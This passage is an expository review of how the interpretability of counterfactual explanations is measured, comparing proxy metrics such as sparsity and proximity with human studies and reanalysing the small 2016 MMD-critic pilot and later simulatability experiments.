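# Measuring whether counterfactual explanations are interpretable: human studies and proxy metrics

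## What counterfactual explanations are and how they are evaluated

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a single decision of a machine-learning model by describing a changed input for which the model would give a different, specified output. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The explanation might be that the bank would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, the paper behind most later work on the subject. They were writing about European data-protection law and what a company could usefully tell someone whose application a computer had rejected. A neural network may contain millions of interacting variables, and their state is extremely hard to convey to a layperson. But they argued that knowing some of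 the facts on which a decision depended is enough for someone who wants to understand it, contest it or get a better one next time.

Researchers usually shorten "counterfactual explanation" to "counterfactual". For a classifier, the original class is the one the model assigns to the input (here, refusal), and the target class is the one it assigns to the counterfactual (approval).

The idea comes from philosophy. David Lewis held, roughly, that "if S had been the case, Q would have been" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S does. Freiesleben (2020) points out in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that closeness matters for explanations too. An alternative input that is near but not nearest may include changes that don't affect the outcome. If the successful version of the applicant has both a higher salary and a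 different gender, the applicant may wrongly conclude that gender counted.

### Searching for the nearest change

Wachter and colleagues turned the search into an optimisation problem. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights until its outputs match known answers. To find a counterfactual, they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. Write x for the original input, x′ for the changed one, f for the model and y′ for the desired output. The problem is then:

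minimise over x′, maximise over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is a prediction loss, which falls to zero as the model's output reaches y′. The term d penalizes distance from the original input, and λ sets the weight of the prediction loss relative to that penalty. In practice, one solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. This search can stop at a local optimum, so Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

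The choice of d strongly affects which counterfactual is found. They suggested dividing the absolute change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies in the data, and adding up the results. Minimizing this sum tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation easier to communicate.

They also tested a worse choice of distance on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. With a plain squared distance, the search returned values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the data contain only 0 and 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6 for two of the five students shown. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so changing them added very little to the distance. Adjusting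 each feature for its standard deviation brought the averages back to between 2.6 and 3.5.

Three measures follow from this set-up. *Validity* is whether the model assigns the counterfactual to the target class. *Proximity* is how small the total change is, and *sparsity* is how few features change. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), a review of 39 papers, illustrates them with a woman whose mortgage application has failed. An extra $50,000 of income would get her the loan, but if $10,000 would be enough, that is more useful to know, and having one thing to work on is better than having five. Sparsity and proximity can conflict, since one large change may be greater in total than several small ones.

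The same measures are still in use. Stefanowski (2026) lists them in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* and finds no clear guidelines on which to apply beyond checking validity. Optimisation-based methods include particular measures in their objective, and the papers introducing them generally report better results than earlier methods on selected measures. A good score may therefore show little more than that the optimisation worked.

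### When the nearest change explains nothing

A counterfactual can be valid and very close to the original and still be useless to a person. Researchers have known since 2014 that changes too slight for anyone to notice can make a classifier put a picture in the wrong class with high confidence. They call the altered pictures adversarial examples, and they find them by searching for a very small change that alters the output. Wachter and colleagues noted the overlap with counterfactuals and described such a picture as "a counterfactual by a different name". A person who asks what would have made a handwritten 0 count as a 5 learns nothing about fives from seeing the same 0 with some random dots around it.

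The overlap goes beyond a family resemblance. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) worked it out in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. Take a model whose score is linear near the input, f(x) = w·x + b. The shortest step to a target score s is then

(s − f(x)) / ‖w‖² · w

which runs straight at the decision boundary. With suitable settings Wachter and colleagues' method takes exactly this step, and so do two standard methods of attack, DeepFool and one by Carlini and Wagner. The proof covers only models that are close to linear around the input. But Pawelczyk and colleagues had loan applications in mind, and their experiments used lending and criminal-justice records, so the problem is not confined to pictures.

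Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why the sentence about income seems to explain something when the dots do not. First, attacks on image classifiers mostly use distances that spread the change over many variables. Second, the resulting pictures seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a "possible world". Browne and Swift (2020) rejected both reasons in *Semantics and explanation*. Other researchers had fooled classifiers by changing a single pixel, the sparsest possible change. Adversarial pictures also still fool classifiers after someone prints them and photographs the print, so they can exist in the real world. Browne and Swift attributed the difference to meaning, because people already reason with the concept of income but not with the brightness of one pixel.

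Freiesleben disagrees with them about the definition, arguing that an adversarial example must be an input the model misclassifies. A classifier that was right about every input would still have counterfactuals (this 3 would have to look like that 9), but it would have no adversarial examples. This definition helps explain why the nearest change to a picture is so often adversarial. The space of possible pixel patterns is enormous, and the training pictures fill a tiny part of it, with the classes far apart. A search that moves only a little way from one picture and stops at the first change of class will probably stop in a region with no training pictures, where the model's output is unreliable.

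Which definition is right matters little for judging explanations. Under either one, the objective can reach its minimum at a point that is uninformative to a person, even though it accurately describes how the model behaves. This can happen with loan decisions too. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a house with 2.312 rooms, which is very close to a house with two rooms but makes no sense. Explanations therefore need another property besides validity, sparsity and proximity, usually called interpretability.

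### Interpretable to whom, or close to what

"Interpretable" has two quite different meanings here. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, call a counterfactual interpretable if it lies close to the model's training data, and in particular to the training examples of the target class. Only the first definition mentions people. Requiring closeness to the training data is a sensible way to avoid the dots around the 0, since few training images of a 5 look like that. Whether it also makes an explanation understandable can only be tested with people.

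Doshi-Velez and Kim were unhappy with how researchers checked such claims in 2017. Much of it, they wrote, came down to knowing interpretability when you see it. They proposed sorting evaluations by how much of the real situation they keep:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users to work on the real task. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors make diagnoses with it, and the researcher counts the errors they catch. A natural baseline is how well explanations written by other people help with the same task.
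- *Human-grounded* evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that laypeople can take part. They might pick the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. They might also have to work out what change to an input would produce a different output.
- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people. The researcher computes some formal quantity, a proxy metric, that stands in for human judgment or performance.

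Proxy metrics are attractive because experiments with people take time and money and need ethical approval, which may be more than a machine-learning group can manage. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge these difficulties and say that proxies may also suit immature methods or cases where testing people would be unethical. But they think proxies are most appropriate once someone has validated them, for instance in an experiment with people. A researcher who presents sparser explanations as evidence of a better method is assuming that someone has already shown sparsity to be a good proxy for interpretability.

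That assumption was poorly supported for counterfactuals. Keane and colleagues found that most researchers named no ideal level of sparsity, and that the few who did gave figures ranging from one or two changed features to between eight and thirty. In the first direct tests, run by a group at the University of Ulm, participants rated explanations with two or three changes well above those with one.

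Van Looveren and Klaise introduce two proxy metrics, later known as IM1 and IM2, which use autoencoders (networks trained to compress and rebuild their input) to estimate how well a counterfactual fits the training data. Their survey of related work briefly contrasts these metrics with a small 2016 pilot study by Kim and colleagues, which measured how accurately and efficiently people completed a prediction task. Van Looveren and Klaise chose computed metrics because they wanted an instance-level benchmark, one that scores each counterfactual separately. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, the pilot is human-grounded and the metrics are functionally-grounded, so the metrics still need supporting evidence from people.

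### How often researchers test with people

Researchers do not often test counterfactual methods with users. Keane and colleagues surveyed 100 methods and reported that researchers had tested 21% of them with users. In the body of their paper, they count 117 papers, of which 36 included some kind of user study and 25 tested the paper's own method. The 21% seems to be 25 out of 117, since 25 out of the 100 methods would be 25%. Only seven papers compared one method with another in a user study. Many of the other studies compared counterfactuals with no explanation, which may show that counterfactuals help but cannot show which way of generating them is best.

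No newer count for counterfactuals alone seems to have replaced this one, and *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) still relies on the 21% and the 7%. Several later counts cover explainable AI as a whole. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 major-conference papers that introduced an explanation method. One in five evaluated the method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

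Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They started with 18,254 papers from the Scopus database, narrowed these to 253 by keyword, and found by reading them that 128, or 0.7% of the original set, had run a study with people. This figure is best taken as a lower bound. The search looked in titles and abstracts for words like "human" or "user" followed by words like "evaluation", "test" or "feedback", but not "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. Nauta and colleagues' one in five is nearly thirty times as high, but it covers only papers that proposed a method at a leading conference.

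The most recent figure, 11%, falls in between. It comes from *Position* (2026), which calls for more work on the foundations of explainability and counted how many of the papers it surveyed included user studies. In the same survey, 56% of papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the model has learned. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026), which draws on eleven earlier surveys, also found practice heavily skewed towards proxies, and Stefanowski likewise describes functionally-grounded evaluation as dominant.

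Some of the studies with people are also weak. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable, or had them choose between the new method and a plainly worse alternative that contained grammatical errors or faulty logic.

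## The 2016 pilot study of accuracy and speed

Testing whether an explanation helps people get something right is more demanding than asking them whether it seems clear. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, define a method as interpretable if the people using it can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Van Looveren and Klaise contrast their own metrics with the small pilot study in this paper. The study did not involve counterfactuals. Participants used example photographs to predict which group in the data an animal photograph belonged to, rather than to predict a classifier's output.

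The definition also applies to counterfactuals. An applicant who learns that the bank would have lent to them at £45,000 should be able to predict what the model would do at £47,000. If most applicants still predict wrongly after seeing a method's explanations, the method fails by this definition, however sparse or realistic the explanations are.

### The case for judging explanations by performance

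The main advantage of measuring how accurately people answer questions is that researchers don't have to agree beforehand on what a good explanation looks like. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe the usual alternative, in which a researcher declares a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, and then works within that class. They ask how one would compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes. The number of features and the number of prototypes are in different units, but the percentage of correct answers is in the same unit for both models. It could also be used to compare a counterfactual with a very different kind of explanation.

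A performance test can also prove its designer wrong. Someone may find an explanation perfectly clear and still misunderstand the model, which a wrong prediction would reveal but a favourable rating would not. The word "efficiently" also matters, because without it a method could do well by giving people the complete data, from which a patient enough person might work out the answer. If people are timed, that method scores worse because they take longer.

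Kim and colleagues' method, MMD-critic, selects typical examples from a dataset (prototypes) and examples that the prototypes represent badly (criticisms). They first tested it without participants, on handwritten digits. A simple classifier gave each new digit the label of the most similar prototype, and its error rate was comparable to or lower than the rates with prototypes from older methods. The classifier did not use criticisms, so they needed human participants to test the paper's main claim, that criticisms help people.

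### How MMD-critic picks its examples

In the slides for their conference talk, Kim and colleagues say criticisms are needed because people over-generalise. Someone who has seen only tidy portraits of a dog breed may form too narrow an idea of it. When they ran the method on images of two breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white photograph, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes.

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures how far apart two distributions are. It needs a kernel k(a, b), which is a formula for how similar two examples are. A common choice is exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), which equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For photographs, Kim and colleagues did not compare pixels. They compared lists of 2,048 numbers that an image-recognition network computes from each picture. For a dataset X of n examples and a set S of m prototypes, the squared discrepancy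 is:

MMD²(X, S) = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, sⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Each sum runs over all pairs. The first term is the average similarity within the dataset, which doesn't depend on the prototypes. The middle term lowers the total when the prototypes resemble many of the examples, and the last term raises it when the prototypes resemble one another.

Suppose there are ten photographs of foxes: six standing, three asleep and one in a costume. Two photographs have a similarity of 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The best single prototype is a standing fox, which gives a squared discrepancy of 0.26. Adding a second standing fox leaves it at 0.26, while adding a sleeping one reduces it to 0.06.

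MMD-critic also adds one prototype at a time, always taking the example that helps most. Kim and colleagues proved that for suitable kernels this shortcut achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement over having no prototypes. Their condition on the kernel is strict. With 100 examples, the similarity between any two would have to be less than about a millionth of an example's similarity to itself.

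To find criticisms, the method computes for each remaining example x:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, sⱼ)

This is the average similarity of x to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A large positive value means the data are dense around x and the prototypes are not. MMD-critic picks examples where f is far from zero, and an extra term favours criticisms that differ from one another. Because f can also be strongly negative, some criticisms may come from regions that the prototypes over-represent, so "examples the prototypes miss" is a slightly loose description.

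### What the participants did

For the pilot, Kim and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. Each question showed six groups within one kind of animal (for foxes, these included red fox and kit fox) and a new photograph drawn at random from one of the six. The participant had to say which group it belonged to. Random guessing would be correct about 17% of the time.

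The conditions differed in which photographs represented each group: 100 images, prototypes only, prototypes with criticisms, or a random sample. The last three sets contained the same number of images, so criticisms replaced some prototypes rather than adding images.

Four men took part. Each worked under all four conditions, so that a participant who was good at telling foxes apart would not favour one condition. A balanced Latin square set the order of the conditions. For conditions A, B, C and D, one such square consists of the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each condition appears once in every position and directly follows each of the others once, which evens out the effects of practice. Each man answered 21 questions, the first three for practice, and had to take a break after every question.

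Such a square needs at least four participants. The slides for the talk list three, which would leave the orders unbalanced, and Kim and colleagues do not explain the difference.

| Images shown | Accuracy (SD) | Minutes per question (SD) | Correct answers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 (0.80) | 0.64 |
| Prototypes only | 75% (41) | 1.04 (0.28) | 0.72 |
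| All images | 56% (33) | 1.86 (0.67) | 0.30 |
| Random sample | 55% (38) | 1.31 (0.59) | 0.42 |

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The last column is accuracy divided by time and does not come from Kim and colleagues.

The most interesting row may be the one for all images. MMD-critic chooses prototypes to minimise MMD, which is zero when a dataset is compared with itself, so no selection can score better than showing every image. Yet participants did about as badly with all the images as with a random handful, and took longer. If each of the six groups had 100 images, a question involved 600, and 1.86 minutes allows less than a fifth of a second for each. One participant wrote of the "confusion from trying to discover hidden patterns in a ton of images". The study with people showed that a set of examples can match the data perfectly without being useful to someone with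 two minutes to spend on it, which a score based on the data alone could not show.

The study also collected subjective measures by asking participants ten questions that compared two conditions on a five-point scale. Participants preferred prototypes with criticisms to all the images and to the random sample. Kim and colleagues report no such preference over prototypes alone, but they quote a participant who thought criticisms made a group's defining features easier to find.

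### Accurate or fast

Participants were most accurate with prototypes and criticisms, but they took about 20 seconds longer per question than with prototypes alone, and slightly longer than with a random sample. Adding criticisms raised accuracy by 12.5 points over prototypes alone, but participants gave more correct answers per minute with prototypes alone. The definition of interpretability requires people to be both correct and efficient but gives no way to weigh one against the other, so it cannot rank these two leading conditions without an added weighting.

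How much extra time a gain in accuracy justifies depends on the use. A doctor weighing a serious diagnosis can easily spare twenty seconds, but that may be too long for a moderator with thousands of posts to review. This is a reason to report accuracy and time separately, as Kim and colleagues did, and to decide before the study which matters more.

*Chapter 2 Interpretability*, from Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, includes a later definition that avoids the difficulty by leaving out speed: the degree to which a human "can consistently predict the model's result". This definition also replaces "the method's results" with "the model's result", so it fits counterfactuals better but is a worse description of a study in which people sorted photographs into groups.

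### How much four people can show

The averages are less impressive than they look because the study had few participants. If the 18 scored questions covered all four conditions, each man answered only four or five per condition, and a single mistake lowered his accuracy in that condition by 20 to 25 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues do not make clear what their standard deviations are across. Single answers seem unlikely: a list of right and wrong answers that is 87.5% right has a standard deviation of about 33 points, not 20. Suppose they are across the four participants' scores. A 95% confidence interval, which is a range built to contain the true average in 95% of repeated studies, is then

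mean ± t × SD / √n

with n = 4 and t = 3.18. For prototypes with criticisms this gives 87.5% ± 32 points, and for prototypes only 75% ± 65 points. The second range runs from 10% to 140%. Scores above 100% are impossible, so the formula is a poor fit for data like these, but it does convey how little four scores pin down.

Each man saw every condition, so it is better to examine the difference within each person than to compare these two ranges. That difference may vary less than the scores themselves. Kim and colleagues do not give individual scores, but the standard deviation of the differences cannot be smaller than the gap between the two standard deviations, 41 − 20 = 21 points. Even in that best case, the advantage of adding criticisms is 12.5 ± 33 points, so by this analysis the pilot cannot establish that criticisms add anything to prototypes.

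The evidence is somewhat stronger in the comparisons with the other two conditions. Prototypes with criticisms scored 31.5 points higher than all images, with a margin of ±21 in the best case and ±61 if the men's scores in the two conditions were unrelated. They scored 32.5 points higher than the random sample, with margins of ±29 and ±68 under the same two assumptions. An effect is plausible in both comparisons, but the margins exclude zero only if the men's scores were very closely correlated across conditions.

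Since nobody can score above 100%, four scores averaging 75% can have a standard deviation of 41 points only if one of them is about 15% or lower, which is no better than guessing. The other three must then average about 95% or more. So the whole advantage of adding criticisms could come from one man who did badly with prototypes alone, perhaps because he was given a difficult set of animals.

By a rough calculation from the same figures, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12.5 points would need about two dozen participants in the best case, and just over a hundred if scores in the two conditions were unrelated. An online study could feasibly recruit either number.

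### The missing comparison and the missing sequel

The study had another limitation that more participants would not have fixed. In the reviews the conference later published on NIPS's page for *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016), one reviewer points out that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. The random-sample condition tests the prototypes against the same number of unselected images, but no condition does this for the criticisms. That would require showing people the prototypes plus some other images chosen at random. Without this comparison, any benefit from the criticisms might come from seeing a little variety, and MMD-critic's way of choosing them might contribute nothing.

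Another reviewer wanted a comparison with existing algorithms for finding outliers, which criticisms closely resemble. Kim and colleagues seem to have agreed, since the slides for their talk list human experiments against outlier methods as future work. A third reviewer asked for a clearer account of the procedure and a table of results. The published paper gives the results in the text instead of a table, and the doubt about the standard deviations remains.

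None of the six reviewers objected to the number of participants, although one called the study small. Two praised the paper for including a user study, which suggests that such studies were rare. Jitkrittum (2017) raised the objection soon afterwards in journal-club slides also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, which included "only 3-4 human subjects" in a list of questions about the paper.

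Kim and colleagues called the study a pilot in the abstract and a "preliminary study" in the text. They described criticisms as a promising direction and said they intended to complete a larger user study of how prototypes and criticisms together affect understanding.

That study does not seem to have appeared. I found no matching title in Kim's own list of publications or in dblp's *Been Kim*, a bibliography page that runs to December 2025. The results may be in a paper with a different title. Kim lists a 2019 paper as the follow-up to MMD-critic. It describes a way to find the training examples most responsible for a model's predictions, and which examples it chooses depends on how the classifier represents them.

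Other researchers have since run larger tests comparing well-chosen examples with random ones. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) had a final sample of 631 people. In *ProtoTEx* (2022), participants predicted a model's decisions correctly 50% of the time with the method's examples and 43.3% with random ones. Neither study compared prototypes with and without criticisms, so the pilot's central question is still open, but papers continue to cite its answer. *SAMOSA* (2025), which is about choosing the most useful examples for people to label, cites the pilot as showing the value of criticisms and does not mention how many people took part.

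## What larger human studies measure and where they mislead

The 2016 pilot was limited because it had very few participants, and they sorted photographs instead of predicting what a model would do. Starting in 2019, researchers ran experiments with hundreds of people. Most of these measure simulatability, how well a person can predict a model's output for a given input, using three kinds of question. In a simulation question, the participant sees an input and predicts the output. In a verification question, the participant also sees a suggested output and says whether the model would produce it. In a what-if question, the participant says how changing part of the input would affect the output.

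A counterfactual explanation is supposed to help people answer what-if questions. The loan applicant, for example, might ask whether the bank would have lent to them if they had earned £5,000 more and had the same debts.

### Running a model by hand

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked the same people all three kinds of question. Their models were decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules, and participants could see every rule. One version described which foods an alien likes in which settings, and the other described which drugs treat an alien's symptoms. The rules were about aliens so that nobody could answer from general knowledge. In a what-if question, participants might have to say whether a proposed treatment would work as before if the symptom "hoarse" were replaced with "anxious".

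Lage and colleagues wrote rule sets that differed in one kind of complexity at a time:

- *Size*: 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each output.
- *Intermediate concepts*: 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions that the participant had to work out on the way to the answer. Some had a name and a line of their own, and others sat inside a longer rule.
- *Repetition*: the relevant conditions appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

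Each had two versions, which made six experiments. They recruited 150 people per experiment, 900 in all, and kept the 367 who passed a set of practice questions and didn't stop for more than five minutes on any question.

The pilot had left open how to weigh accuracy against speed. Lage and colleagues settled this beforehand by telling participants to put accuracy first. As a result, no kind of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy, and the differences appeared in how long people took to reach a correct answer. Each extra intermediate concept added about 6 seconds and each extra line about 1 second, while repetition had no clear effect. Over the ranges they tested, that is about 24 seconds for concepts and 8 or 9 for lines. Giving a concept its own name, which one might expect to help, made people 8 to 13 seconds slower. (The paper's text places the significant effect of size in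 the recipe experiment, but its table of results has it in the clinical one.)

What-if questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people got more of them wrong. The estimated effect in the clinical experiment on size implies that someone who got 90% of simulation questions right would get about 69% of what-if questions right. The real gap in difficulty is probably wider, because what-if questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

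Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, compared three types of model. They recruited 1,000 people and analysed the responses of the 930 who could do a simple addition and said they had done their best. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a very small neural network by following written steps and filling in the arithmetic. They then predicted each model's output for a slightly different input. The right answer was "yes" half the time, and half of the changes altered the output, so neither guessing nor repeating the first answer would score more than about 50%.

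| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

On the changed input, participants did no better than chance with the neural network. Logistic regression was significantly easier than the network on the what-if question, but not on the simulation question.

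Friedler and colleagues used the same data to test a proxy metric, the number of operations a model performs on a given input. The count varies by input, so one decision tree in the paper takes 17 operations for one input and 32 for another. Participants took longer as the count rose, though the paper has only a plot of the trends in time, without averages. Their accuracy fell clearly only for decision trees. The result is mixed, but Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for this kind of check on a proxy.

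### Experiments with counterfactual explanations

Participants in both of those studies could see the whole model. People who receive a counterfactual explanation usually can't, and have to infer how the model works from individual cases.

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested this with a simulated app that predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It used five features: units drunk, weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person had a full stomach. The 127 participants first made 40 predictions and saw the app's answer after each one. With each answer, 41 participants also got a counterfactual, for example that 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit. Another 43 got a causal explanation (John is over the limit because he drank 4 units), and the remaining 43 got only the answer. Everyone then made 40 more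 predictions about new people, with no feedback or explanations.

Over the two phases, the counterfactual group got 63.6% right, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Half the cases were over the limit, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant, at about two more correct answers in every 40. This is evidence that counterfactuals help people predict, but the effect is small, and it remains unsettled whether they help more than plain causal statements.

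The kind of feature made more difference. All three groups improved with practice on gender and stomach-fullness, but none did on units, weight or drinking time. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of values matters, since drinking time had 60 and gender had only two. Most methods for generating counterfactuals don't account for this.

Their counterfactuals were all of one simple kind, in which a single feature changes in steps until the app's answer flips, so the experiment does not compare ways of generating counterfactuals. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, by Kölmel, Becker and colleagues in Karlsruhe (2026), came closer to such a comparison. In that study, 64 students had half an hour to explore counterfactuals for ten data points. The five features were labelled only with letters, and three affected the outcome. One group received counterfactuals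 from a method with fixed settings. For a second group, the computer randomly varied the settings that made some features more likely to change and kept others unchanged. A third group controlled those settings with sliders.

| Measure (average) | Fixed | Random | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding, out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-reported understanding, 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
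| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Seconds per data point | 65 | 114 | 52 |

The understanding score combined questions about which features mattered, what the model would predict for new cases, and which change would reverse a prediction. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, but with about 21 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between any two was roughly one point out of ten, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The study also had no group without counterfactuals. Still, guessing would probably have scored a little under 5, and the students could not have had prior knowledge of a feature called A, so they seem to have learned from the counterfactuals. Control over the settings made the work harder and more frustrating, but there was no sign that it taught them more.

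### Accurate or satisfied

The Karlsruhe students with the least control felt they understood the algorithm best, although they scored about the same as the others. Warren and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Their causal group predicted slightly better than the control group, if anything, but gave its explanations the lowest satisfaction scores (22.8, against 25.9 for the control group and 27.8 for the counterfactual group). Trust ratings followed the same pattern, so ratings alone would have made causal explanations look worse than none.

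A larger set of studies shows how much people can value explanations that do little to help them. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each on four ways of explaining image classifiers. On average, participants said they would give up the explanations only for a model that was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. But they also found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, and their ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they saw their scores.

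In experiments by Lage and colleagues, people's ratings of difficulty closely followed their response times, so ratings might be an easy substitute for timing. Lage and colleagues were wary of this conclusion because online workers paid a fixed fee earn more per hour when they finish quickly, and may dislike whatever slows them down.

Ratings are still useful because they measure reactions that accuracy does not. An applicant who finds an explanation insulting or baffling may stop reading before learning anything from it. Studies should therefore collect both measures and report them separately. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) collected only ratings from its 167 participants, so it can show what people think of counterfactuals but not whether they learn from them.

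### Predicting the model or making the decision

People in a prediction task pay attention to the model because the researcher has told them to, whereas a doctor or loan officer making a decision is free to ignore the explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether this difference matters with two experiments that used the same photographs of food.

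A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. Some of its explanations showed four similar plates, and others listed the ingredients it had recognised. Participants predicted the AI's answer in one experiment, and in the other they saw its recommendation and then judged the plate themselves. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds.

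| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making their own decision |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw explanations | 183 | 65 |
| Preferred explanation | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| More trusted explanation | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, with similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. When making their own decisions, they also preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Explanations still helped overall. People got 46% right on their own, 68% with the AI's recommendation, and 74% with both the recommendation and an explanation.

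The evidence about accuracy is weaker than the evidence about preference, because accuracy did not reverse. The prediction task showed no difference in accuracy between the two explanations, and the decision task showed one only where the AI was wrong. Among other differences between the experiments, the people predicting the AI's answer knew how much fat was really on the plate, and the people making decisions were paid more. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

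They attribute the reversal to effort. People predicting the AI must study the explanation, so they prefer the one that is easier to use, while people making a decision can skip a demanding list of ingredients and accept the recommendation. A third, much smaller study asked 11 people to make the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, which would fit this account, but 11 people are too few to confirm it.

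Lage and colleagues had drawn almost the opposite lesson a year earlier. The kinds of complexity ranked in the same order on all three of their questions, so they suggested that researchers could save money by using only the simplest question. The two results are compatible, though, because all three questions had people trace the model's rules rather than make a decision of their own. Lage and colleagues said that researchers still needed to connect performance on these tasks to performance on real ones.

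A human study is therefore also an indirect measure of usefulness. The share of correct predictions is a proxy, valid only to the extent that the task resembles how the explanation will be used. That resemblance depends on who needs the explanation. An applicant who plans to try again next year needs to know what the model would do with a different application, and a what-if question tests almost exactly that. But a loan officer who can overrule the model needs to notice when it is wrong, and a what-if question could easily fail to detect an explanation's effect on that, as the prediction task did with the plates of food.

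### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Someone can also predict a model's decision correctly without understanding the model. If participants are told that the bank would have lent at an income of £45,000, asking them about that income tests only whether they read the explanation. Warren and colleagues avoided this by having people predict before seeing each explanation, then testing them on new cases without explanations.

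Labels on image explanations can give away the answer. In the main task in *HIVE*, participants saw four possible predictions for a picture, each with its explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. Anyone who recognised the object could have matched it to a class name and ignored the explanations, so Kim, Meister and colleagues removed the names. They also used bird species that few laypeople can tell apart. On these birds, participants using the best of the four methods chose correctly 71% of the time when the model was right and 26% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing.

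Prior knowledge causes a related problem when the model makes mistakes. An expert who identifies a bird correctly may, for that reason, fail to predict that the model will get it wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) therefore scores choosing the true species separately from matching the model's output, since only the latter measures simulatability.

Another safeguard is to measure what people can predict without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a two-phase test for question-answering models. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, then predicts the model's new answer, first without the explanation and then with it. Any improvement counts as the effect of the explanation.

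The size of that improvement still depends on which changes the researcher chooses. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used a two-phase test on language models' explanations of their own answers. They altered yes/no questions by, for instance, replacing a word with a near-synonym, turning "all" into "some", or adding a relevant fact. Explanations helped both people and AI models in the same role make better predictions, but how much they helped varied with the type of change. When the question included an added fact, the stronger of the two AI predictors was already right 63% of the time without an explanation, which left less room for improvement. The same explanation can therefore appear useful or useless depending on how hard the model's answers are to predict without it.

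### Who takes part

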